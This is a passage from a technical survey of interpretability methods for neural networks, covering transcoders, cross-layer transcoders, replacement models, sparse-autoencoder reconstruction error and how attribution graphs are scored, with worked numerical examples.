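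| Model, active features | Loss rise: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% | 72.7% | – | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% | 71.7% | – | 79.4% |
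| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |

The skip transcoder beats the SAE on both measures in every row. The plain transcoder beats the SAE only on interpretability and damages the network's predictions more. Its loss rise is also larger with 64 active features than with 32, when it should be smaller, which suggests a bad training run or a lot of noise. So the paper's title fairly summarizes the results for skip transcoders, but not quite for plain ones.

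Part of the interpretability gap may come from where the SAEs were placed. Paulo and colleagues put theirs on the MLP's output, while a transcoder computes its features from the MLP's input, which may be easier to describe. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem by using an SAE on the input. They examined 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was, and judged nearly equal numbers to be interpretable: 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. The two studies scored interpretability differently, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but the case for transcoders depends more on their usefulness for tracing causes than on clearer features.

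Transcoders also don't solve the problems of SAE training. Paulo and colleagues found about as much feature absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, although their measurements were noisy. A sparsity penalty encourages the same shortcuts whether the model is trained to reconstruct an activation or to predict a layer's output.

A drawback of the skip path is that whatever S computes has no features and therefore no labels. Effects can still be traced through S, because a linear map passes each earlier feature's effect straight through to later layers. But if S accounts for much of the MLP's output, the transcoder's features explain correspondingly less of it. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of S to future work.

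### Features that write to many layers

The transcoders described so far each cover one layer. This is a poor fit if the network spreads a single computation over several layers, as it may well do. Neighbouring layers read almost the same residual stream and add their outputs to it, so two successive MLPs can share a task much as if they were one wider MLP. Researchers call it cross-layer superposition when a network spreads one feature over neurons in several layers in this way.

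For example, suppose layers 5 and 6 both respond to French questions. Layer 5 writes (2, 1) to the stream and layer 6 writes (1, −1), so together they write (3, 0). Two per-layer transcoders would learn one feature for each layer, each writing to both coordinates. Neither feature shows that the second coordinate cancels out.

Ameisen and colleagues describe another reason why features repeat across layers. In many language models, the residual stream vector grows longer with depth, and normalisation divides by its length before each layer reads it. Older information therefore fades unless later layers write it again. If ten layers amplify "this text is about Copenhagen", the transcoder for each of those layers needs its own Copenhagen feature.

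A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) allows one feature to do all of this. Its features are divided among the network's layers. Those that belong to layer m read the residual stream xₘ at that layer:

aₘ = JumpReLU(Eₘxₘ)

where Eₘ is the encoder matrix and aₘ is the list of feature strengths. The CLT then predicts the output yₘ of the MLP in layer m by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

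ŷₘ = D(1→m)a₁ + D(2→m)a₂ + … + D(m→m)aₘ

Each D(j→m) is a separate decoder matrix, so a feature can write in one direction at layer 5 and in another at layer 6. In the example, one feature at layer 5 would read the stream once and write (2, 1) to layer 5's output and (1, −1) to layer 6's.

Training covers all layers together and minimises

Σₘ ‖yₘ − ŷₘ‖² + λ Σₘ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₘᵢ‖ · aₘᵢ)

The first part is the squared error summed over layers. In the sparsity penalty, aₘᵢ is the strength of feature i in layer m, and dₘᵢ concatenates the vectors that the feature writes at every layer. If a feature writes a vector of length 3 at one layer and a vector of length 4 at another, dₘᵢ has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Multiplying the strength by this length prevents the problem seen in SAE training, in which the strengths shrink and the vectors grow to compensate.

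The tanh function rises almost linearly near zero and levels off at 1. With c‖d‖ equal to 1, a strength of 0.1 adds about 0.1λ to the penalty, 3 adds 0.995λ, and 6 adds almost exactly λ. Doubling the strength of an already strong feature therefore barely changes this penalty, whereas it would double an L1 penalty. For strong features, the tanh penalty roughly counts how many are active, so it causes little shrinkage, and unlike a true count it has a usable gradient.

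This also favors merging features. With c and the strength both at 1, the penalty is about λ for the single feature of joined length 5 and about 2λ for two separate features with lengths 3 and 4. Training would favor the merged feature even if the later layer's response depended on the earlier one's, so a CLT can also skip steps that the network takes.

Ameisen and colleagues found that trained CLTs do use the extra freedom. Some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last, and most fall in between. With the same total number of features, CLTs fitted the network better than per-layer transcoders at equal sparsity and scored higher on interpretability. Cross-layer superposition would predict these results, but they don't prove it, because a CLT also has many more decoder weights.

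### Running the full replacement

In the full replacement model, the attention layers work as usual while the CLT supplies every MLP's output, so errors at earlier layers change the residual stream that later features take as input.

Small errors can then become large ones. Suppose a later feature has a threshold of 1, and in the original network its weighted sum is 1.05, so it fires. If the replaced layers before it supply 10% too little, the sum is 0.945 and the feature doesn't fire. The 10% error in its input has become a 100% error in its output, and every feature that depends on it receives a wrong input. The attention layers also compute their weights from the altered stream, so they may move information from the wrong tokens.

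Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on a small 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the figures for the largest of each:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

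The L0 here counts active features across all layers, so the 18-layer model uses about five per layer. Its first layer has no MLP, which leaves 17 MLPs to replace. This is impressively sparse, since the SAEs in the open collections mostly use 50 or 100 features at a single point.

This replacement gave the same top token as the original on 50% of the harder prompts. Its error averaged 11.5% per layer, which over 17 layers in a row is enough to change the top token half the time. The test is strict, though, because the original's top token sometimes has a close runner-up on these prompts, and a small shift in probabilities can reverse the two. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders of the same total size.

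The 50% figure shouldn't be applied to Haiku, because Haiku's CLT leaves nearly twice the error of the 18-layer model's, even though it has three times as many features and more of them are active. A larger CLT reduced the error in both models. L0 stayed roughly fixed in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku, where Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs. These results don't suggest that Haiku's error had stopped falling as the CLT grew, but a larger network clearly needs a much larger replacement.

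Training the replacement on its own outputs rather than on the original's activations might fix the compounding errors. *CLT-Forge*, an open library described below, reports a similar attempt, in which optimising directly for a score that measures how much of a behaviour the features explain made training unstable and noisy. Most researchers instead accept the errors and add them back in when they study a single prompt.

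### What training costs

A CLT has the same number of encoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders, but far more decoder weights. With 16 layers, a feature in the first layer has 16 decoder directions, one in the second has 15, and so on, for a total of 136 decoder matrices instead of 16. In general, the number of decoder weights is larger by a factor of about half the number of layers.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features on a billion tokens for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor built for AI work. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimated 3,844 hours. Training would take about eighteen times as long for a model four and a half times larger, because the number of features and the number of tokens also increase.

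Comparing the two designs at an equal number of features favours the CLT, because it takes more compute to train than per-layer transcoders. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about the same on others. They also say that groups can expect useful results from per-layer transcoders if they find them easier to build.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give the most detailed account so far of what researchers outside a large company can do. They trained a CLT for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the CLT's encoder and decoder matrices contain about 20 billion weights, some sixteen times as many as the model itself. This size may be why Gemma Scope 2 includes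 CLTs only for its two smallest models.

Memory and storage limit training as much as arithmetic does. The CLT doesn't fit on one processor, so Draye and colleagues give each processor a share of the features and add up the partial predictions. Training also needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP for every token, which took up about 20 terabytes. Storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the files reduced this to about 4 terabytes, but the rounding introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations. This is about as large as the total error of the best CLT for the 18-layer model, so it may limit how accurate a CLT trained on the compressed data can be.

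They also implemented an optimization that Ameisen and colleagues had only suggested. Most features are inactive on any given token, so the decoder can look up only the few active ones. In the Llama run, fewer than 100 features per token were active by a third of the way through training, and from about then the lookup was faster than multiplying by the full matrices.

The resulting CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance. If the two groups normalise their errors the same way, that is close to Anthropic's result for Haiku and well below its result for the 18-layer model. Explained variance measures the fit on the original network's activations, so it can't be compared with the 50% agreement of a full replacement run.

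### Full replacement in image models

Researchers have also replaced many layers at once outside language models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) did so in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. The model starts from random noise and removes it in four steps, running the same network at each step. In the first 19 blocks, text and image have separate residual streams and MLPs and exchange information only through attention. The next 38 blocks process both together.

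Mazur and colleagues trained 32 per-layer transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for each of the two MLPs in the first 16 blocks. Training a group of six took about ten hours on one H100. They also gave each transcoder the current denoising step as an input, because the activations change a lot as the noise disappears. Without it, a text transcoder at layer 6 had about twice the error, and one at layer 12 needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for a similar error. The MLP doesn't receive the step as an input and can only get this information from its activations. Because the transcoder receives it directly, its mechanism can differ from the MLP's in one more way.

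The transcoders' errors were 0.1 to 1.1% of the variance for the text MLPs and 4 to 30% for the image MLPs. Mazur and colleagues then replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders, without adding the errors back, and generated images for 512 prompts. They compared the final latents, the compressed form of an image that a decoder turns into pixels, with those of the original model. The average cosine similarity was 0.784, where 1 means the same direction. In the examples they show, the images kept their composition, object positions, broad outlines and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges were lost or changed.

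The similarity of 0.784 can't be compared directly with 50% agreement on the next token, because a picture can be slightly wrong in many places and still be recognisable, while a top token either matches or doesn't. The score is also hard to judge without knowing how similar images from unrelated prompts are. The last 41 blocks were left in place and may have corrected some of the errors. Still, errors from 16 blocks could build up over four denoising steps, and they didn't ruin the image.

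*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took another approach to networks that classify or represent images. Its replacement model uses TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, and links features in neighbouring layers. The attention layers and MLPs still lie between those features, so the strength of each link has to be calculated from gradients on a particular image, which has the difficulty described at the start of this section. Gradients in these networks are also noisy, and a method for correcting them improved the results by up to 1.6 times.

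To test an explanation, Kim and colleagues kept only the features they had selected, set the others to their median values, and measured how much of the network's preference for the target class remained. Averaged over explanations of different sizes, the selected features preserved 94.1% of that preference in a standard vision transformer, and 85.1% and 82.3% in DINOv2 and CLIP, two other widely used image models. Randomly selected features preserved 27 to 30%. A limited set of features can therefore account for most of one class's score. However, the graph from which Kim and colleagues select also includes the SAEs' errors as nodes, so the test doesn't show how well the network would run on features alone.

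They also switched off the selected features at one layer and measured how much the activity of the selected features in later layers fell. The average drop was about 54% in all three networks. The links therefore reflect real influence, but nearly half of the later features' activity remained and must have come from elsewhere.

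## What the reconstruction error contains

Most of the language-model dictionaries described so far leave roughly 10 to 30% of the variance unexplained. Adding features will reduce this error if it consists of properties the dictionary hasn't learned yet, but won't help much if it consists of something that no short list of features can describe.

### What could be in the error

Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark examined this question in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which they first posted in October 2024. They write an activation as a sum of properties that the network represents, each with a strength wᵢ and a direction yᵢ, plus a dense part that involves too many dimensions for a few directions to capture:

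x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + dense(x)

If an SAE has learned only the m most common properties, and those imperfectly, its error is

x − x̂ = (properties it hasn't learned) + dense(x) + (mistakes on the m properties it has learned)

The first term should shrink as the dictionary grows, because new features can pick up the next most common properties.

The dense term should hardly shrink as the dictionary gets wider if L0 stays the same. Whether it is noise or something the network uses that spans thousands of dimensions, sixty active features can't capture much of it. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian data as a control, and Shi and colleagues compare the result with SAEs for GPT-2 small. The error fell with the number of features n roughly as 1/n^0.04 on the noise and 1/n^0.26 on the real activations. At those rates, making the dictionary ten times wider removes about 9% of the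 error that depends on width for the noise and 45% for the real activations.

Adding features may only slowly reduce the error from curved representations, such as the circle that represents the time of day. But Shi and colleagues point out that curvature alone doesn't make the error level off above zero.

The reconstruction can be wrong even for properties the dictionary has learned, for example because a feature fires too weakly, fails to fire, or has a slightly wrong direction. Widening the dictionary would not obviously reduce these mistakes. So if the error levels off as the dictionary grows, the cause could be dense structure, these mistakes, or both.

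### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by measuring how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They tested 329 SAEs from two similar collections, Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest, using R², the share of the target's variance that a regression explains.

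The first regression predicts only the size of the error:

‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a·x + constant

The reported R² values range from 0.70 to 0.95, but the layer-by-layer values are low in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation or the number of active features, did much worse except in the earliest layers, where token identity predicted better than the activation did.

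The second regression predicts the whole error vector:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx + constant

Here R², averaged over the coordinates, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. It was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features.

Since the SAE computes x̂ from x, some function of x predicts the error exactly, but it is surprising that a linear function predicts it so well. Shrinkage alone does not explain this. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the regression had only learned to undo this, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1 rather than the observed value of about 0.5.

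Engels and colleagues split the reconstruction error into a linear error, which is Bx plus the constant, and a nonlinear error, which is the remainder. To measure the nonlinear error's share of the activation's variance, they add the linear error to the SAE's reconstruction and compute the FVU of the sum.

### How the two parts change with width

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. In the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, but there were too few SAEs to be sure of the trend. A higher L0 also reduced the nonlinear part.

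Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 at about 60:

FVU(n) = 0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317

The formula gives an FVU of about 0.31 for 16,384 features and 0.22 for a million. If the shrinking term represents properties that the SAE hasn't learned, they make up about 40% of the smaller dictionary's error but only 15% of the larger one's. If the curve holds at larger widths, some linear error will remain even in a very large dictionary, because the formula's constant term, 0.186, is larger than the nonlinear FVU. Engels and colleagues suggest that this remaining linear error is the dense term.

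Engels and colleagues tested whether wide SAEs fail on the same tokens as narrow ones. For pairs of SAEs with different widths, they tried to predict the wider one's squared error by multiplying the narrower one's by a single constant. This worked well for every pair, though less well when the widths were far apart. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as width increased, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed mostly the same. Researchers can therefore use a small SAE to predict which passages a much larger one will reconstruct badly.

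### Testing whether the parts differ

A regression can split any vector into a part it predicts and a part it doesn't, so the split might not mean anything. Engels and colleagues ran two main tests of whether the two parts differ in kind.

The first test applies the size regression to each part separately. If part of the error is a sparse sum of missing properties, its squared length should be easy to predict from the activation. For example, if an activation is the sum of two perpendicular properties with strengths of 3 and 2 when on and 0 when off, its squared length is 9 with only the first on, 4 with only the second on, and 13 with both on. Three times the first strength plus twice the second gives the same three numbers, so a linear function predicts the squared length exactly. The prediction is only approximate when strengths vary or directions overlap slightly.

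The squared length of the full activation was almost perfectly predictable. The linear error also scored well, while the nonlinear error scored notably lower.

The second test used an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. A new SAE was trained on each part of the error. The one trained on the linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left about 59%. A language model's predictions of when features fired were also about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error.

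Both tests suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing properties than the linear error, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. A linear map turns a sparse sum of properties into another sparse sum with the same strengths, so the linear error would keep some of the activation's sparse structure even if the SAE had already learned those properties. The gap in the second test is also small, and both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained.

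The nonlinear error isn't harmless, whatever it contains: as noted earlier, both parts raise the next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size.

### Two attempts to shrink the nonlinear part

If the nonlinear error came mainly from the encoder choosing the wrong features or strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good combination of features for each activation separately. Gradient pursuit used as many features per activation as the original encoder.

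Gradient pursuit reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. The encoder mistakes it can fix therefore seem to explain little of the nonlinear error. Gradient pursuit is a greedy search, so it may not find the best combination of features, and it can't correct errors in the decoder's directions.

The second attempt used information from earlier in the network. Engels and colleagues predicted the error of an SAE on the residual stream from SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it, using each reconstruction separately. Each explained 4 to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% in the total error. These predictions could make diagrams of the network's computation a little more complete, but they leave most of the error unexplained.

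The paper also reports that the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, predicts 50% of the nonlinear error. Some correlation between the two is unavoidable, because the nonlinear error is x − x̂ minus a linear function of x and therefore includes x̂.

### What linear predictability doesn't prove

In the earlier three-coordinate example, the dictionary missed only the third coordinate. If it always misses that coordinate and reconstructs the others exactly, a linear function that copies the third coordinate predicts the error perfectly, whether the coordinate holds a rare property, a dense signal or pure noise. Linear predictability therefore shows that the missed information is present in the activation in a simple form, but not that it would make a readable feature or that the network uses it.

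Missing properties can also end up in the nonlinear error. Under superposition, a linear function that detects a missing property also responds to some of the properties the SAE has already learned. Because of this interference, the regression can predict only part of the missing property.

Engels and colleagues tested how well their method handles this. They used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations, so that they knew every property exactly, and hid some of the properties to imitate missing ones. They then added noise either to these activations, to imitate the dense term, or to the SAE's output, to imitate mistakes. The estimated dense term had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations and 0.10 with the noise added to the output. For the estimated mistakes, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.90, respectively.

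However, the method failed on activations built from random directions. Even without added noise, the part of the variance it couldn't explain changed with the number of hidden properties, when it should have stayed constant. The labels "dense" and "mistakes" are therefore reliable only if the network's properties are arranged more like SAE features than like random directions, which nobody can check directly.

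The R² for the error vector is also easy to misread because, as Shi and colleagues note, an average over coordinates isn't the share of total variance predicted. This matters for the statement in Engels and colleagues' abstract that a linear function can predict about half of the error vector. If one coordinate of the error has a variance of 99 and an R² of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.9, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression predicts only about 11% of the total variance.

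### Medical text and missing properties

An SAE trained on a narrow subject can use its features for properties that are rare in general text. If much of the linear error comes from properties an SAE has no features for, a narrowly trained SAE should have less linear error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions with answers (roughly 50 million tokens), and compared them with the Gemma Scope SAEs.

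The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance at every L0. Their features included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for the sense of taste. O'Neill and colleagues list Gemma Scope features from the same kind of text, including one for the word "often" and one for forms of "get".

A linear function predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, which fits the idea that the medical SAEs' features captured some of what Gemma Scope leaves in the linear part of its error. But the medical SAEs had a higher nonlinear FVU. O'Neill and colleagues describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller, which is hard to reconcile with that result, since nonlinear FVU measures the size of this remainder relative to the activations. The safer reading is that specialising reduced the total error and its linear part, but not the nonlinear part.

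Some of the improvement may also come from the data. O'Neill and colleagues formatted all the examples the same way, which makes the text more predictable. They trained on 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, which leaves little for a separate test. Still, we would expect a dictionary to best fit the kind of text it was trained on, and the advice to train on the text you want to study seems sound.

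### Which properties can stay in the error

Dorrell approaches missing properties from theory. He asks which ones an optimal L1 dictionary could leave in its error, given the features it has learned. Let u be the direction of a missing property, with length 1, and let s be its strength minus the average strength, with variance σ². For every feature with direction d, the value of

−cos(d, u)

must lie between the smallest and largest values that λs/σ² takes while that feature is off. Here the L1 penalty is 2λ times the sum of the feature strengths. If the condition fails, a small change to the feature's strengths would lower the loss, so the dictionary wasn't optimal.

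Suppose a missing property is active on 1% of tokens, with a strength of 1, and is independent of all the features. With λ = 0.1, the condition requires its cosine similarity with each feature's direction to be at most about 0.10. A rare, independent property can therefore stay in the error if its direction overlaps little with those of the features. A larger sparsity penalty λ raises this limit, so properties with more overlap can also stay in the error.

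The result is different for a property that occurs only with a learned one. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador", and the two directions are perpendicular. Whenever the dog feature is off, there is no labrador, so λs/σ² has only one value, a negative one. But −cos(d, u) is zero, so the condition fails. Dorrell concludes that the dog feature must absorb some of the labrador direction.

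The dog feature may absorb only a little of the labrador property. Suppose ordinary dogs are (1, 0), labradors are (1, 1), and one dog in ten is a labrador. Ignoring the penalty, the single direction that fits them best is about (1, 0.11). The feature therefore adds a small labrador component to every dog's reconstruction, while most of what distinguishes a labrador stays in the error. The error on an ordinary dog has a small negative labrador component, so even an error caused by one missing property doesn't exactly match that property.

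These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to an idealised L1 dictionary rather than to any particular encoder. Dorrell also tested a version of them on SAEs trained on web text. The clearest violations came from computer code, where features that had tracked formatting or individual bytes in the web text fired on whitespace. The error on code therefore contained structure that these SAEs could usefully have captured if they had been trained on code. Together with the medical results, this suggests that what a network's reconstruction error contains depends partly on the text used to train the dictionary and the text used to test it.

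### Are the errors unusually harmful?

Engels and colleagues summarise a 2024 dispute about whether SAE errors do more damage than their size suggests. Wes Gurnee's post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* found that SAE reconstructions raised the next-token loss more than activations changed by the same amount in a random direction.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and later Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, replied that random directions were the wrong comparison. They instead changed activations along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, and found that the reconstruction error did no more damage than these changes.

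The choice of baseline matters because a change in a random direction is spread across all the dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random change of length 0.5 typically moves any one coordinate by only about 0.016. If a later layer depends on a few particular directions, a random change will barely move the activation along them. The difference between two real activations is more likely to lie along directions in which activations normally vary, and later layers have presumably learned to respond to those. An SAE's error probably lies along these directions too, since it consists of pieces of a real activation.

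The reply removes the reason for thinking that SAEs fail strangely, but Gurnee's observation still matters when interpreting an FVU. You can't infer how well a network will tolerate an SAE error from how well it tolerates random noise of the same size.

### A better fit doesn't make effects easier to combine

A dictionary can also lower its FVU by reconstructing parts of the activations that hardly affect the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features for the direction with the highest variance. At positions after the first token, replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs had no real effect on the output. An SAE trained to preserve the output used two features for the same direction.

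Researchers often want to know what several features do together, but low reconstruction error seems to help very little with this. For example, the French-question neuron from the section on transcoders outputs 0.5 when the text is both French and a question, and 0 otherwise. Even if an SAE represented both properties without error, adding their separate effects would not give their joint effect. Over the four possible combinations, the best additive formula leaves a third of the variance in the neuron's output unexplained.

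Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of removing separate features add up in real networks. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed the contributions of different subsets, and recorded how the model's output changed. They fitted an additive formula to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of variance that the formula fails to explain. In their main tests on three models and six tasks, the median SAR was between about 0.015 and 0.08, so adding up the separate effects often predicts the combined effect quite well.

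They then compared six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B on three tasks. For each prompt, they measured how often the additive formula was wrong about whether removing a subset would raise or lower the output, and how much worse its choice of the best subset was than the true best. FVU was almost uncorrelated with either kind of mistake (−0.11 to 0.03), while the correlations for SAR ranged from 0.20 to 0.43.

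SAR has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the same additive formula as the mistakes it is supposed to predict. The FVU result is more informative. Among these six SAEs, closer reconstruction didn't make the combined effects of features more predictable. Ma and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in place throughout, so their experiment doesn't measure how the error itself affects the output.

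## How the error enters an explanation of a model's output

A full replacement model gives different outputs from the original model too often to explain what the original did. So to explain the original's output on one prompt, researchers build a version that matches it exactly on that prompt but may not match it on others. Ameisen and colleagues call this a local replacement model.

### Building a local replacement model

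To explain an output, researchers first run the original network on the prompt. At every layer and token, they record the attention weights, the numbers that normalisation divides by, and the MLP's output.

Then they run the prompt again with a CLT, or per-layer transcoders, in place of the MLPs. This time the network reuses the recorded attention weights and normalisation divisors instead of computing its own, which is what "freezing" means here.

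The transcoder's outputs differ somewhat from the MLP's, so the local replacement model adds the difference, called the reconstruction error, back as a constant at each layer and token. If the MLP wrote (2, 1) to the residual stream and the transcoder writes (1.8, 0.7), the error is (0.2, 0.3).

With the error added back, the replacement model gives the same predictions as the original. Its first layer receives the same token vectors and uses the recorded attention weights, so attention adds the same output to the residual stream. The transcoder's output plus the error equals the MLP's output by definition, so the second layer also receives the same input as in the original. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

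Adding the error back makes the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly, however poor the transcoder is. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder's weights were random, or if it had no features at all, in which case the error would be the entire MLP output. Exact agreement is therefore no evidence that anyone understands the network. The explanation's value depends on how much the features contribute to the output and how much the errors do.

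### From features to a graph

Within one token, a transcoder feature's contribution to a later feature is a simple product, if one leaves normalisation aside. Freezing makes this exact and extends it to effects that travel between tokens. For a source feature s and a target t,

edge weight = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is how strongly the source fires, and wₛₜ is the sum over all the linear paths from the direction the source writes to the direction the target reads. A path can run straight along the residual stream or pass through attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), which carry the signal to other tokens. Each head multiplies the signal by its frozen attention weight and by a fixed matrix.

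Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on an early token, and we want to calculate its effect on the logit of "Denmark" at the end of the prompt. A logit is the score a network gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. One attention head attends to the early token with a weight of 0.5, and its matrix adds 0.8 to the logit per unit of the feature, so this path contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per unit. Another head has an attention weight of 0.1 and a matrix effect of −1, so it contributes −0.1 per unit. If there are no other paths, wₛₜ is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the edge weight is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

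An attribution graph collects these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely outputs. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any constant term. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) stresses that the edges are exact only if you treat the attention weights and normalisation divisors as fixed.

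The error at each layer and token also gets a node. Its outgoing edges are calculated like a feature's, with the error vector in place of the feature's output vector. But it has no incoming edges, because the local replacement model treats the error as a constant. In the real network, the prompt and the earlier layers shaped the whole MLP output, including the part the transcoder missed, so the error did have causes. If you trace an answer backwards, every path ends either at a token of the prompt, where an explanation ought to start, or at an error node, whose causes the graph can't show.

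### Scoring a graph

To measure how much of a graph traces back to errors, Ameisen and colleagues convert edge weights into shares by dividing the absolute value of each edge coming into a node by the sum of those absolute values. If the "Denmark" logit receives 1.2 from a feature, 0.4 from a token and −0.4 from an error, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the same example, the feature receives 0.7 from the token and 0.3 from another error at an earlier layer. For simplicity, the two errors are counted as one node, so the graph has four nodes.

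The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The **replacement score** is the fraction of the output's influence that goes all the way back to the prompt without ending in an error:

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62

The other 0.38 comes from the errors, 0.2 directly and 0.18 through the feature.

The **completeness score** is more forgiving. It asks what fraction of each node's direct inputs comes from something other than an error, and it averages over nodes according to their influence on the output. The logit has a weight of 1 and a non-error fraction of 0.8. The feature has a weight of 0.6 and a non-error fraction of 0.7. That gives

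(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.76

The pruning code from Ameisen and colleagues weights each output by its probability instead of by 1. With a single output, this scales both weights equally, so the ratio does not change.

Real graphs have far too many paths to list. If A is the matrix of shares, A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum has a closed form:

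B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B is the total influence of one node on another by every route.

The scores use absolute values, so they don't distinguish errors that support the answer from errors that oppose it. In the example, the error lowers the logit, which would be 1.6 instead of 1.2 without the error's direct effect. A replacement score of 0.62 therefore means that 62% of the influence, whether it supports or opposes the answer, can be traced to its origin. It doesn't mean that 62% of the answer would remain if you deleted the errors.

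### The published scores

The figures Ameisen and colleagues publish for their 18-layer model come from one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Both dictionaries have 10 million features.

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The average scores over a set of 260 prompts also improved most with the change from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders. Adding features improved them too, with diminishing returns.

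Two graphs can have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the influence survives each step backwards, 64% survives two steps and only 41% survives four. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If completeness is the fraction that survives each step, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for per-layer transcoders, close to the published 0.61 and 0.37. Some of this agreement is luck, because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT does better here mostly because it needs fewer steps, with about as much error at each one. It doesn't show whether the network itself takes so few steps.

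Scores from different models are hard to compare. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Those CLTs leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, about twice as much as the CLT for the 18-layer model, but their graphs score higher. The choice of prompts or the difference between the models could explain this.

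### What pruning costs

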